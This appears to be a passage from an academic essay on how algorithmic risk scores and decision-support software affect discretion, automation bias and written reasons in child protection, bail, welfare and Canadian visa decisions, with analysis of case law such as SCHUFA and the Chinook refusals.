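Access to the score changed which children the teams chose to investigate at a given level of risk. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it did not. Children the teams chose not to investigate also suffered somewhat less harm later when the score was available. The teams' discussion notes referred more often to timing (with words such as "new" and "prior"), siblings and custody. Grimon and Mills infer that the score spared the teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could pay more attention to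 what had changed. The improvement appeared almost entirely in complex cases.

The study also examined whether the teams should have deferred to the score. Among children with the highest score whom teams did not investigate, average harm was nearly 0.6 standard deviations above the mean when teams lacked the tool, but only about 0.1 above it when they had it. Teams with the tool appear to have become better at judging when a high score did not require a visit. In a simulation, investigating the highest-scoring 30% of children led to a slightly worse outcome than the teams achieved with the tool, even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm. The difference was not statistically significant, so the simulation does not prove that human judgement added accuracy.

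The trial also bears on selective adherence. Without the tool, teams investigated low-scoring Black children much more often than other low-scoring children. With the tool, the rates were similar. Low scores may have counteracted a stereotype rather than being disregarded because of it. However, the sample included only 170 Black children, so this result is tentative and needs further study.

There is also reason for some caution about the main results. Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds of hospital visit in advance, but not the index that combines them, and none of the six shows a significant effect on its own at the usual 5% level. In the February 2026 version of their paper, they corrected earlier drafts by removing 544 children whose teams had not used the tool and withdrawing a strong statistical result on group disparities that came from a software problem.

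*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a similar trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. There, supervisors' decisions did move towards the score. Children with the highest predicted risk received more services and more foster-care placements, with little change for the rest, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. The drop in reports is encouraging but ambiguous. Grimon and Mills found that repeat reports were a noisy measure of harm, and there are fewer occasions to report maltreatment of a child who has left the home.

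Both tools seem to have helped, although agreement with high scores rose in only one county. It is uncertain whether they would help as much in benefits or asylum decisions. The Colorado teams were doing triage, for which a prediction about the future is relevant. A deputy deciding whether a pay cut was unreasonable is applying a legal standard to past events, and a forecast has little bearing on that. The deputy also usually works without four colleagues who can object to a careless reading of the score. Even in child protection, the law limits what a score can settle. Colorado workers must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse however low the score, and a high score does not justify investigating conduct that the state does not define as abuse or neglect.

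### Judges and bail

Judges who decide on pretrial release are closer to administrative adjudicators. In both roles, a single legally trained official applies the law to one person, often quickly and from a short file. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on how risk scores affect pretrial release decisions, mostly in the United States. They conclude that the effects so far have been modest at most, that judges often override the advice, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance.

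The best evidence in the review is a randomised trial, with a sample of 1,891, in which the court received a risk assessment with a recommendation in only some cases. When the court had the recommendation, its decision matched it 70% of the time, but having it did not significantly change how often the court released people who went on to offend or imposed stricter conditions on people who would not have offended. Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated only one judge, although the review refers to "judges", so the null result may reflect that judge's habits.

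The 70% figure also shows that an agreement rate doesn't measure whether overriding the recommendations was right. In the same setting, the recommendations alone were wrong more often than the judge's unaided decisions, usually by being too harsh, so overriding them was often sensible. If the tool had been better, the same rate of overriding could have done harm.

Other studies in the review come closer to separating good overrides from bad ones. One, by Angelova and colleagues, covered 62 judges and found that some did better than the algorithm and others did worse. The better judges seemed to use relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The worse ones gave weight to an out-of-state address, which was not a good predictor of misconduct. An average across all the judges would have hidden this difference. An agency might likewise have some adjudicators who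 should override more often and others who should override less often.

Field evidence also fits selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a study of Kentucky courts by Stevenson, which found that judges tended to accept low scores for white defendants but override similar scores for Black defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a Virginia study by Stevenson and Doleac, which found that departures from the algorithm's sentencing advice led to longer sentences for Black people. The judges may have had information that the researchers lacked, so the pattern does not prove prejudice in any one case. But it is more worrying than a four-point difference in a survey, because it comes from decisions with real consequences.

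The reviewers are a little too reassuring about over-reliance. Frequent overrides show that judges do not accept every recommendation. They do not show how judges respond when a recommendation is wrong and the file contains evidence against it, which is the situation that defines automation bias. However, Stevenson and Doleac found that the advice lost influence over time, which is evidence against the fear that deference grows with familiarity.

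Bail decisions are also easier for researchers to check than benefit decisions, because records show whether a released person returned to court. No later event shows whether a pay cut was unreasonable, so a benefit agency would have to measure accuracy by asking experts to decide the same claims independently.

### Automated proposals in Swedish social assistance

The closest match to adjudication is in Sweden, where software in some municipalities takes over part of the investigation in social assistance cases and proposes a decision, which a social worker may review. A Stockholm University project compares decisions from before and after the software was introduced, for different groups of applicants. It uses the national standard for assistance as a reference point. The project description includes no results.

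A before-and-after comparison could show that approvals fell after the proposals were introduced, but the cause could be automation bias, more accurate application of the rules, or a change in who applied. The project's interviews on when social workers reconsider a proposal may help researchers interpret such a change. To identify automation bias, they would also need to know which proposals were wrong and whether the file contained evidence of the error.

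### Deciding before seeing the advice

One remedy is to have adjudicators record a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation. This is meant to keep the advice from shaping what they look for. There is some experimental support for it. When people judged simulated criminal cases, wrong advice from a supposed AI system reduced their accuracy more if they saw it before forming their own judgement than if they saw it afterwards.

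The Colorado child-protection teams followed a weaker version of this order. They heard the whole allegation before anyone looked up the score, then discussed both before deciding. This order may have helped, but the trial cannot show whether it did because every team used it.

A provisional decision can also make people stubborn. An adjudicator who has already written "award" may look for reasons to dismiss a correct recommendation to refuse. If the tool is right 90% of the time, a one-percentage-point rise in the share of correct recommendations that adjudicators reject cancels out a nine-point rise in the share of wrong ones they catch. Deciding first is therefore most promising where the tool is mediocre or the adjudicator has good information that the tool lacks. It also takes time, and agencies usually buy these tools to save time.

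### Showing uncertainty

A recommendation could come with an estimate of how likely it is to be right, which in principle could help a great deal. Suppose the tool with 90% accuracy reports high confidence in four-fifths of claims, and is right in 97.5% of those and 60% of the rest. The adjudicator from the earlier example would reduce accuracy in the first group and improve it in the second. If the adjudicator followed the tool in the first group and used independent judgement in the second, joint accuracy would be 91.8%, compared with 88.5% when the adjudicator treats all claims alike.

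An agency could ask adjudicators to spend more time on the uncertain claims and to require strong evidence before overriding a recommendation on the high-confidence ones. It could not skip review of the high-confidence claims, because that would be full automation.

This would work only if the estimates were well calibrated, meaning that the predicted probabilities matched how often the outcomes occurred. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few studies of criminal risk tools report calibration. A tool that reported 97% confidence but was right 80% of the time would steer adjudicators away from the claims they most needed to check.

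Information about uncertainty may still help adjudicators, but putting a percentage on the screen may not be enough to make them use it. The Colorado screen showed the teams the estimated probability of foster care beside the score, and even the highest score, 20, corresponded to a probability of only 48%. The teams seem to have discussed only the score. A general statement of reliability also seemed to have little effect in the teacher experiments, where most participants overrode a score that they had just learned was 95% accurate, although there was no comparison group that went without the statement.

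### Withholding the recommendation

A tool can also give information and leave the decision to the adjudicator. The best evidence for this design is the child-protection trial in Colorado, where teams received a score without a recommendation and children's outcomes improved. Grimon and Mills think it mattered that the workers had information that the algorithm lacked. The score covered only the past, so the teams had an obvious reason to keep considering current circumstances.

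However, the trial only compared giving teams a score with giving them none. No group received a recommendation on whether to investigate, so the trial cannot show that withholding one caused the improvement. Teams could also have treated a score of 20 as an instruction. These teams did not, perhaps partly because their training used examples of high scores that did not justify an investigation and low scores that did not rule one out.

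A tool that doesn't recommend an outcome can still influence the decision, since an asylum summary that omits something can mislead an official. But the adjudicator at least has to reach a conclusion, which makes it harder to sign a decision without actually deciding the case.

To do this, Nevada would have to change what its tool produces, because a referee who reads a draft ruling sees the recommended outcome. The tool could instead list the disputed facts, with the relevant testimony and provisions beside each, and draft the ruling only after the referee enters a decision. The state would probably save less time than it hoped, but the referee would no longer start with an answer to approve.

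## What discretion the adjudicator keeps

A Nevada referee who starts with a draft ruling has the same legal power to decide an appeal as one who starts without a draft, but may use less of that power. That difference would not appear in any statute. Writers on software and discretion often disagree because some use "discretion" for the legal power and others for how adjudicators use it.

### Discretion in law and in practice

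A legal rule can leave room for choice in its conditions or in its consequences. Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, explains this with an imaginary by-law on fruit sellers. If an inspector finds rotten fruit, the health authority may close the shop, fine the owner or publicise the matter in the local newspaper. The by-law does not define "rotten", so somebody has to judge whether the fruit meets that condition. Somebody also has to choose the penalty. German law readily treats the choice of penalty as discretion, but allows officials latitude over a condition such as "rotten" only in specific cases. Colorado's unemployment Act has examples of both. "Unreasonable" is a condition, while the power to consider extenuating circumstances when a worker drops out of alcohol treatment concerns the consequence.

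Practical discretion is harder to find in a statute. An adjudicator decides which questions to press, whom to believe and when to stop asking, and usually nobody else knows there was a choice.

Suppose a Colorado worker dropped out of treatment because her mother was dying and had no other carer. Suppose also that the labor department uses a program that imports the clinic's attendance record, drafts four questions about the missed sessions and turns a status bar green when the worker has answered them. None of the questions covers why she stopped going. The deputy can still ask her why, believe her over the clinic and excuse her. But asking means adding a fifth question to a claim that looks finished, with forty more claims in the queue. A deputy who doesn't ask never learns that there was anything to excuse, and so has no occasion to use the discretion the law still gives.

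A different program could have the opposite effect. If it found a mention of the mother's illness on page 12 of the file and put it beside the attendance record, the deputy would have more facts to consider when exercising discretion.

### Reduction

A common claim is that decision support reduces discretion. Once a program fixes the criteria, an official who wants to depart from them has to argue against a result that already looks official. The best evidence comes from employment services. In Sweden, officials formally made the final decision, but the service strongly restricted departures from the algorithm's recommendation, and officials felt that it undervalued their professional judgement. In Poland, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into groups, and officials overrode it in fewer than 4% of cases. Putri and Syahrina discuss both cases in *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation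 of Bureaucratic Discretion* (2026) and conclude from the Polish figure that officials' formal authority had not given them practical power.

The figure is an acceptance rate, so it cannot show on its own whether officials deferred to the system or agreed with it. The Swedish evidence is stronger on this point because it includes the restriction. In Portugal, employment counsellors kept much of their discretion. Their system was immature, poorly integrated into their work and built on data from 2009–2010, so they sometimes accepted its results only to justify a decision or satisfy a requirement.

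Officials can also regain some discretion by changing the system's inputs. Putri and Syahrina describe an American child welfare algorithm called CANS, which 80% of practitioners said contradicted their expertise. Some caseworkers altered the input scores to raise foster care payments. This was a kind of discretion, but a reviewer who looked only at the algorithm's output would have missed it.

Reducing discretion can be beneficial. Bell (2021) lists inconsistent decisions and departures from policy by low-level officials among the endemic problems that AI might in theory help agencies address. The competing principle is that agencies should judge people individually by announced criteria. Narrowing the deputy's choice would help a claimant whose deputy dislikes people who quit, but it would hurt the woman whose mother was dying.

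### Release

Supporters of automation often claim that it frees officials to use their judgement on hard cases. Trelleborg is a good place to examine this claim because it was the first Swedish municipality to automate decisions on social assistance. For *Digital Discretion*, Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen (2022) interviewed politicians, managers and caseworkers there between 2017 and 2019, read the municipality's reports and went through the online application.

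An applicant enters income, rent and other expenses online and books an appointment for the next day. At the appointment, a caseworker asks about the applicant's job search and draws up an activity plan. A software robot then logs into the case system as a caseworker would, copies the application and prepares the figures for checking against other agencies' records. It checks that the applicant has a working activity plan, then produces an award, a partial award or a refusal. The municipality built the robot by filming a caseworker at work and programming the steps.

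By the municipality's count, the robot handled 30% of online applications entirely and another 55% in part. Caseworkers kept the complicated refusals and the appeals. A manager explained that awards were much easier to program, because a refusal can have many grounds and the municipality has to justify it clearly.

Officials told the researchers that they had more time for activity plans, expert opinions and appeals. This supports the release claim, but only two interviewees were caseworkers, and the researchers did not measure the hours saved. They also did not interview applicants or test whether decisions were fair and uniform, so the study cannot show that hard cases received better decisions. Some of the saving probably came from full automation, since nobody had to open 30% of the files. An office that used software only for support would still need an official to consider every easy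 case.

The time that automation saves goes to hard cases only if managers let adjudicators spend it on them. Suppose an office spends 350 hours a month on routine claims and one hour on each of 300 hard ones. If software took over the routine claims and all the staff stayed, adjudicators could spend more than two hours on each hard claim. If the office halved its staff, they would have 65 minutes for each. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen mention anecdotal evidence from other municipalities that the savings could go towards budget cuts.

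### Relocation

In 2002, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described a change from street-level officials, who deal with citizens directly, to screen-level officials, who still decide but within limits set by software. In a system-level bureaucracy, they argued, the software makes most decisions, and discretion moves to its designers and to those who write the rules in code. According to Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen, Zouridis and colleagues suggested in 2020 that automation could end discretion in decision-making altogether.

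The clearest support for the relocation claim comes from Poland. The people who designed the profiling system chose the criteria and the scoring. Some of the criteria had no basis in the legislation, including a person's reasons for registering as unemployed and willingness to commute long distances or move for work. Caseworkers kept some freedom in how they interpreted and entered the answers. In Trelleborg, whoever chose the caseworker to film also helped decide whose way of working the robot would repeat.

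People other than designers also gain influence. Putri and Syahrina report that in Västerby, another Swedish case, control passed partly to job coaches, who could not make the legal decisions that caseworkers made. In British and Swedish welfare systems, employers, landlords and tax authorities supply data that shape the outcome, often without thinking of themselves as decision-makers.

"Relocation" is a slightly misleading word for all this. The deputy stops using the power to excuse the woman whose mother was dying, and the designer gains a different power, closer to making a rule. The designer chooses criteria once, for every claimant, and hears from none of them. Coding open rules raised the same problem, but there people could at least read the threshold and object to it.

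The three claims conflict less than their supporters suggest, because they often describe different tasks in the same office. A Trelleborg caseworker has less say in calculating a household's needs, the people who programmed the robot have more, and the caseworker may have more time for the activity plan. But the claims conflict when they describe the same task. If a program drafts the refusals as well as the awards, an official with plenty of time may still do little more than approve the drafts. Researchers can find out whether this happens only by following the same task before and after an agency introduces the software.

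### What a review of 21 studies found

Putri and Syahrina studied whether the effect on discretion varies between policy sectors. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for work on automated, algorithmic or AI-driven decisions in public administration and found 272 records. Limiting the search to open-access social science publications in English left 93, and excluding four from before 2020 left 89. They screened these, read 63 in full and kept 24 empirical case studies. They then removed three that covered several sectors, which left 21.

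Each sector was classified on three dimensions. The first is the level of automation, on a scale from an earlier typology by Boos. A system can *prepare* a decision by supplying information, *suggest* one for a human to approve, *offload* it by acting unless a human intervenes, or *supersede* the human entirely. The second is where discretion is exercised (at street, screen or system level), and the third is whether discretion has been curtailed, enabled or continued much as before.

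| Sector | Studies | Level of automation | Where discretion sits | Change in discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social welfare and public health | 13 | Suggesting | Screen | Curtailed |
| Labour market | 4 | Offloading | System | Curtailed |
| Permits, licences and similar administration | 2 | Suggesting | Screen | Enabled, partly curtailed |
| Policing | 1 | Preparing | Screen | Continued |
| Courts | 1 | Suggesting | Screen | Enabled, partly curtailed |

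The main finding is that automation's effect on discretion depends on how standardised the work already was. Employment services sort people into categories through repetitive, data-driven steps, so software can take over more of the decision. Welfare decisions depend more on a person's circumstances, and officials keep a role in unusual cases. This finding is plausible and fits the difference between closed and open rules.

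But the table follows that pattern only loosely. Putri and Syahrina describe permits and licences as formal, procedural and bound by rules, which should make them the easiest work to standardise. Yet they classify discretion there as mostly enabled, and say this is because the need for accountability keeps a human in the final step. That may be right, but then standardisation alone does not predict what happens to discretion.

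A single label for a sector also hides variation within it. The "curtailed" label covers Portugal, Sweden and Poland. It also covers Trelleborg, where Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen found a positive effect on officials' discretionary practices, and Snow's interviews, in which only one of 13 practitioners deferred to the tool. The "enabled" label for courts rests on one Dutch study of software that helped paralegals prepare cases. The paralegals correctly identified the judges' decisions 67% of the time without the software and 48% with it, which fits poorly with "enabled", although the judges could still disregard the drafts.

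The policing row is based on a study of Dutch national security advisers, whose work is very different from street policing. The same study appears in the list of welfare cases, so the review's 21 entries cover 20 different works. Ten of the entries come from Sweden and the Netherlands. Because the review includes so few studies outside welfare, its comparison is better treated as a hypothesis about how sectors differ than as a measurement of those differences.

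### Fettering, delegation and the individual case

Courts decide whether an official exercised a power lawfully in a particular case, not how much discretion the official has in practice. Several legal doctrines are relevant to an official's use of software.

The rule against fettering discretion allows an agency to have a policy, even a precise one. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (House of Lords, 1970), a company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The ministry refused an investment grant because its policy excluded items that cost less than £25. The Law Lords upheld the refusal because a ministry may apply such a rule as long as it stays willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. By the same reasoning, an official may follow a system's recommendation in nearly every case but must stay open to reasons for departing from it.

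Delegation is improper if a statute gives a power to one person and another exercises it without authority. *Computer says "no"* (2017), an article by the Australian barrister Hogan-Doran, quotes Justice Melissa Perry's warning that permission to delegate to a human official does not automatically cover a computer. Australia's Migration Act expressly lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the minister's own.

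Perry also asked, but did not answer, what happens when a program determines some elements of a decision and an official determines the rest. Decision support ordinarily works this way. If a program concludes that a Colorado worker accepted the pay cut, and the deputy then considers only whether the cut was reasonable, the deputy has decided just one of the two issues in the decision he or she signs. A court could treat the program's conclusion as evidence that the deputy adopted, or as a separate decision that nobody had authority to leave to a program.

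The duty to consider the individual case requires the official to deal with what matters in this person's claim. Officials can breach this duty without fettering or delegating their discretion. The Dutch officials who sanctioned people without weighing their circumstances did so. But courts do not quash a decision over every omission. Hogan-Doran notes that in Australia merely overlooking evidence is not enough to quash a decision, and that a judge asks how important the material was to it.

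### The Australian principles since 2004

The Australian Administrative Review Council, which advised the government on administrative law, examined these problems early. CIO's *Government review finds humans better experts than software* reported that by 2004 most federal departments and agencies used some rules-based decision software, with the tax office and the benefits agency Centrelink among the heaviest users. The Council set out 27 best-practice principles. It thought that systems that *make* decisions generally suit only decisions without discretionary elements, but that systems that *help* a decision-maker could have a wider role.

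According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making Better Practice Guide* (2025), automating something as complex as discretion carries legal risk because it could easily fetter the decision-maker, produce irrational outcomes or mishandle relevant considerations.

The Council's principles became the basis of that guide, which first appeared in 2007. The 2025 edition is still cautious about automating discretion. It tells agencies to get independent external legal advice first, because Australian courts have not clearly settled whether a human must exercise every discretion personally. It is more permissive about systems that support officials by breaking down the factors, linking to guidance and requiring them to record reasons.

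In the 2019 edition, the Commonwealth Ombudsman advised agencies to make sure that a system did not constrain an official's discretion and that it expressly told the official when a question was a matter for judgement. The section on discretion in the 2025 edition omits both pieces of advice. Both editions recommend systems that permit human judgement only "where it is relevant", and the designer will usually decide where that is. The hypothetical Colorado program would satisfy this recommendation if its builders had thought that reasons for leaving treatment were irrelevant.

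The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, makes a similar distinction between systems that decide and systems that help in its guidance for people who prepare legislation. Its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) states that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision. The bill must also name, by position, the person who is ultimately responsible. Senate committees check whether a proposed system could fetter discretion by applying fixed criteria inflexibly.

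In 2026, Australia moved away from the Council's position on systems that decide. The National Disability Insurance Scheme funds support for more than 770,000 people with disabilities. Barlow, in *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns*, reported that a government bill would let the scheme automate discretion and evaluative judgement, which is believed to be a first for Australia. The Human Technology Institute (2026) told a Senate committee that the bill would cover many types of decision. The government described the bill more mildly. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) gives processing claims and payments as examples, and describes an amendment that requires the agency to publish details of certain arrangements at least seven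 days before they start. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026).

No general law has followed yet. The government was still consulting on a framework for automated decisions in September 2026, when Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, proposed her own. Her bill would give humans the power to override computer-generated decisions (Chaney, *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care*, 2026), which most users of decision support already have.

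### The SCHUFA ruling

The Council's distinction between deciding and helping assumes that the two can be told apart. The Court of Justice of the European Union questioned that assumption in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates scores to predict people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it declined to give the details. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

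Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. SCHUFA argued that Article 22 did not cover the score, because the score only prepared for someone else's decision.

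The court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led lenders to refuse a loan. The court reasoned that treating the score only as preparation would leave a gap in the person's legal protection, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain a calculation it had not made.

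The SCHUFA ruling does not forbid scores or the use of discretion alongside them. Covilla reads it as permitting automated processes that involve discretion, with safeguards such as transparency and human intervention on request. German administrative law is stricter. It lets an authority fully automate a decision only if a statute permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority can avoid this restriction by having an official approve the result, since the decision is then no longer fully automated. After SCHUFA, however, that approval may not be enough to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR.

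How far the ruling applies to public administration is uncertain. A benefit office that calculates a score and relies heavily on it looks much like SCHUFA and the lender combined. However, the gap that worried the court arose because the score and the refusal came from separate organisations, whereas a claimant can ask a single agency about both. The ruling also fits scores better than summaries. An official may draw strongly on a summary of an asylum interview, but the summary does not point to one outcome as a low score does.

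### An official who never overrules the system

Suppose a benefits official receives an automated recommendation with every claim. She may overrule it, but must write a justification, which takes half an hour. Accepting it takes one click. In a year she decides 500 claims and never overrules a recommendation.

If the system were right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, the chance that all 500 recommendations were right would be less than 1%, so she has almost certainly approved some errors. But her record does not show which ones, or whether she considered those claims and misjudged them or never considered them.

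That makes fettering hard to prove. Requiring officials to justify overrides is not unlawful in itself, since an agency may ask them to explain departures from a policy. The requirement also guards against careless overrides, which can make decisions worse. A claimant would have to show that the official treated the recommendation as binding in this claim. Good evidence would be an unusual circumstance that the claimant raised and the decision ignored, which is one reason Canadian visa applicants have concentrated on the written reasons for refusals. A manager's instruction never to depart from the system would be stronger evidence, but few managers would put one in writing.

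The doctrine of delegation helps a claimant even less, because the official holds the power and her name is on the decision. The claimant could argue that the official surrendered that power to the program, but would need the same evidence about what she did with the file.

An Australian case suggests a more radical argument, that the benefit official who clicks "accept" without thinking may not have made a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (Full Federal Court, 2018), a tax officer had entered details into a template system, which generated a letter that appeared to waive the interest on a tax debt. The majority held that the letter was not a decision, because a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and the officer had not gone through one about the interest. This argument could also hurt claimants. Pintarich lost the waiver, and awards the official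 approved without thinking could be open to challenge.

The duty to consider the individual case is the most useful of the older doctrines, because a claimant can argue a breach from the case file. If the claimant's letter mentioned the mother's illness, and the decision does not deal with it even though it mattered under the Act, a court can find a breach without deciding whether the official deferred to the software. But the claimant must have raised the point, so the doctrine gives little help to someone who left it out because the program had no question about it.

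SCHUFA deals with the pattern most directly. A court can look at how strongly decisions generally depend on the score, without reconstructing one official's reasoning in a single case. If an official has always accepted the system's scores, that is relevant evidence, though it should not be conclusive. Stronger evidence would be that similar claimants received different decisions whenever the system scored them differently. Poland's officials, who overrode the algorithm in up to 4% of cases, would be harder to judge than an official who never overrides it.

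Even a claimant who won on this ground might gain little. Human intervention is one of the main safeguards under Article 22, but it may come from another official who sees the same recommendation and has to fill in the same half-hour form to disagree with it. The agency could have the second official decide before seeing the recommendation, or require a short explanation for accepting it as well as for rejecting it, so that agreeing was no longer the only quick way to finish the claim.

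## How written reasons change

Suppose the Colorado deputy refuses the pay-cut claim and writes that the cut was reasonable because the whole workshop took it. Having to give a written reason makes the deputy check whether the file supports it. The worker learns what to dispute, for instance by producing a colleague's payslip, and a hearing officer or a court can compare the finding with the payroll.

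The written reasons for a decision are not always the reasons that led to it. The deputy might have decided to refuse the claim as soon as the file showed that the worker quit, and only then looked for a ground. But when deputies write their own reasons, the decision and the text at least come from the same person. If software supplies the text, an adjudicator can sign reasons that they neither wrote nor relied on in deciding.

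Frémont expected expert systems to make refusals more informative and easier to challenge. An ideal system would also show the user any contrary reasoning the same facts could support. The accuracy of his forecast depends on the kind of text the software produces.

### Rule traces

An expert system can print a rule trace, a record of the rules it applied and the facts it applied them to. For a Colorado worker who is due $500 a week and earned $18,000 in the base period, the trace would show the Act's wage rule, the $20,000 it requires and the $2,000 shortfall. The deputy only has to add the evidence for the wage figure. A reviewer can repeat the calculation, and the worker knows that a missing payslip could change the result. The trace also records how the program reached its conclusion, rather than a justification written afterwards. Frémont's forecast holds for closed rules like this one.

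For an open rule, the trace is only as informative as the deputy's entry. If the deputy clicks "no" when prompted to say whether the reduction was unreasonable, the trace will show only the click and the section of the Act. The deputy still has to write down why, because a reviewer can't learn the reason from the trace.

### Standard text and Chinook

Many systems offer officials standard sentences instead of a trace. A standard sentence identifies the ground for a decision, but the official has to add the facts that make that ground apply to the person. Without those facts, a reviewer can see which ground the official chose but not whether the official considered the person's evidence. The Dutch housing letters showed that standard text can omit reasons even when the calculation behind it is correct.

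Canadian visa refusals provide the most detailed record of this practice. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the department that decides visa applications, introduced a tool called Chinook in March 2018. IRCC's *Processing aids* describes it as an Excel-based program that displays an applicant's information on one screen, so officers don't have to wait for several to load. Officers prepare their decisions in Chinook, including a rationale for each refusal, and the tool transfers them to the department's main case system. According to IRCC, Chinook uses no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions, although it displays notes from other automated tools.

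IRCC credits Chinook with increasing the number of applications an office processes by up to 35%. Some of the increase comes from faster screens, but the program's Module 4 also gives officers pre-generated reasons for refusal that they can tailor to the applicant. Officers need a rationale only when they refuse, so ready-made reasons reduce the work of refusing but not of approving. That could tempt an officer in a hurry to refuse a doubtful application. IRCC's figure doesn't measure refusal rates, so it can't show whether this happens.

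Unsuccessful applicants can ask the Federal Court to review a refusal. Several have argued that Chinook made the decision, or at least corrupted it.

### The argument that the software decided

In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man had applied at the Canadian embassy in Turkey for a work permit for entrepreneurs and self-employed people. He argued that his refusal was based on artificial intelligence in the form of Chinook. In a passage quoted by BC Injury Law, Justice Brown accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, which is more than IRCC concedes about Chinook. But he found that a visa officer had made the decision, and he held that the use of AI was therefore irrelevant, since the court reviews whether the decision was fair and reasonable. He wrote, in a passage quoted by CILA, that a different approach would "elevate process over substance".

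Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, read *Raja v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (Federal Court, 2023) narrowly. On their reading, a general objection to Chinook is not enough, but an applicant can still try to connect the tool to a specific error. The applicant in *Raja* could not, because he had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to miss anything important.

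An Albanian grandfather's challenge failed for a similar reason in *Pjetracaj v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (Federal Court, 2025). He claimed that Chinook had refused him a visitor visa. Justice Go found no evidence of this and also rejected his complaint that the reasons were generic. The officer had noted a $10,000 deposit made the day before the bank issued the statement and a job contract that lasted only one year, which showed that someone had looked at his file.

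### Boilerplate

Applicants have done better when they challenged the reasons themselves. *Safarian v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (Federal Court, 2023) concerned an Iranian industrial engineer who wanted to study for an MBA. The officer's notes consisted largely of stock statements that Justice Grammond had seen repeatedly and that appeared to come from Chinook. He held that boilerplate is acceptable in itself, but that the court must be satisfied that the officer considered the facts of the case.

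Tailoring a template does not help if the added sentences make no sense. In that refusal, the officer's specific objections were worse than the stock statements. The officer objected that the MBA was in a different field from the engineer's first degree, that he had held the same job for seven years, and that his employer had promised him a promotion without mentioning a raise. Justice Grammond called this reasoning "devoid of logic", since people often take an MBA after a different degree and some years of work.

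In *Khosravi*, decided the same year, the applicant had explained that she wanted to build and run a resort hotel on her family's land in northern Iran. The officer answered her study plan with three stock sentences, and the Federal Court found that the officer had not adequately considered the plan. Justice Grammond noted the use of Chinook but did not find that it had caused the error. The legal newsletter *Issue #140* (2024) reported that in *Kashefi* (2024), the court found the reasons in a form letter too generic.

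Repeated wording does not prove that an officer paid no attention. Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made with AI* describes a case in which family members who had relied on the same documents received largely the same reasons. The court thought that different reasons would have been more troubling.

A stock sentence can also turn a case-by-case test into a fixed rule. In *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (Federal Court, 2024), an officer doubted that a student's ties to Iran would "motivate departure from Canada" because her son was coming with her. Her husband was staying behind, and the officer did not explain why the son mattered more. Justice Battista quoted an earlier ruling that refusing an application on this ground in effect refuses everyone who travels with a relative. The same phrase about motivating departure appears in a couple's refusal in *Jahanian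 v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (Federal Court, 2024).

### Doubts about honesty

The couple in *Jahanian* won on a different point. They had submitted bank balances and property documents that appeared to show enough money for a master's degree at Université Laval. The officer wrote that the property documents were "for demonstration purposes only" and did not reflect the couple's legitimate resources. Justice Norris read this as an accusation of dishonesty. An officer may disbelieve applicants but must first give them a chance to respond. This officer had not done so, and Justice Norris set the refusal aside.

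The court in *Jahanian* did not rule on Chinook. The couple had filed almost 500 pages of exhibits, mostly about the tool, but their lawyer dropped the argument about it at the hearing after the government objected that it was new.

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) reports a broader claim by that lawyer, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, who has since argued that Chinook's uniform reasons are replacing the language of disbelief with the language of insufficiency. An officer who finds the evidence insufficient can refuse without contacting the applicant. If Moayyed is right, an officer who disbelieves an applicant could choose a sentence about insufficient funds and avoid the duty to ask. The court would no longer see the words that revealed the officer's disbelief in *Jahanian*.

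This is plausible, but it is one lawyer's observation. Moayyed also acted in *Mehrara*, where Justice Battista found no sign that the officer had disbelieved anyone. Researchers could test whether the language changed by comparing refusals from before and after March 2018 in cases with similar financial evidence.

### Why the court looks at the stated reasons

Fatemah Mehrara, the student in *Mehrara*, had trained in chemical engineering and planned to take a management degree. She explained that the pandemic had stopped her production business and that she needed new skills to build another. The officer wondered why she would study when she had a business to maintain. Justice Battista set the refusal aside because the officer had contradicted her evidence without saying why.

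Mehrara had also asked the court to stop presuming, in Chinook cases, that an officer has considered all the evidence, and to find the official record incomplete because IRCC deletes Chinook's material every day. CILA's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the Use of Assisted Decision-Making Tools* notes that the court had left open the question of the missing spreadsheets in a 2022 case, *Ocran*.

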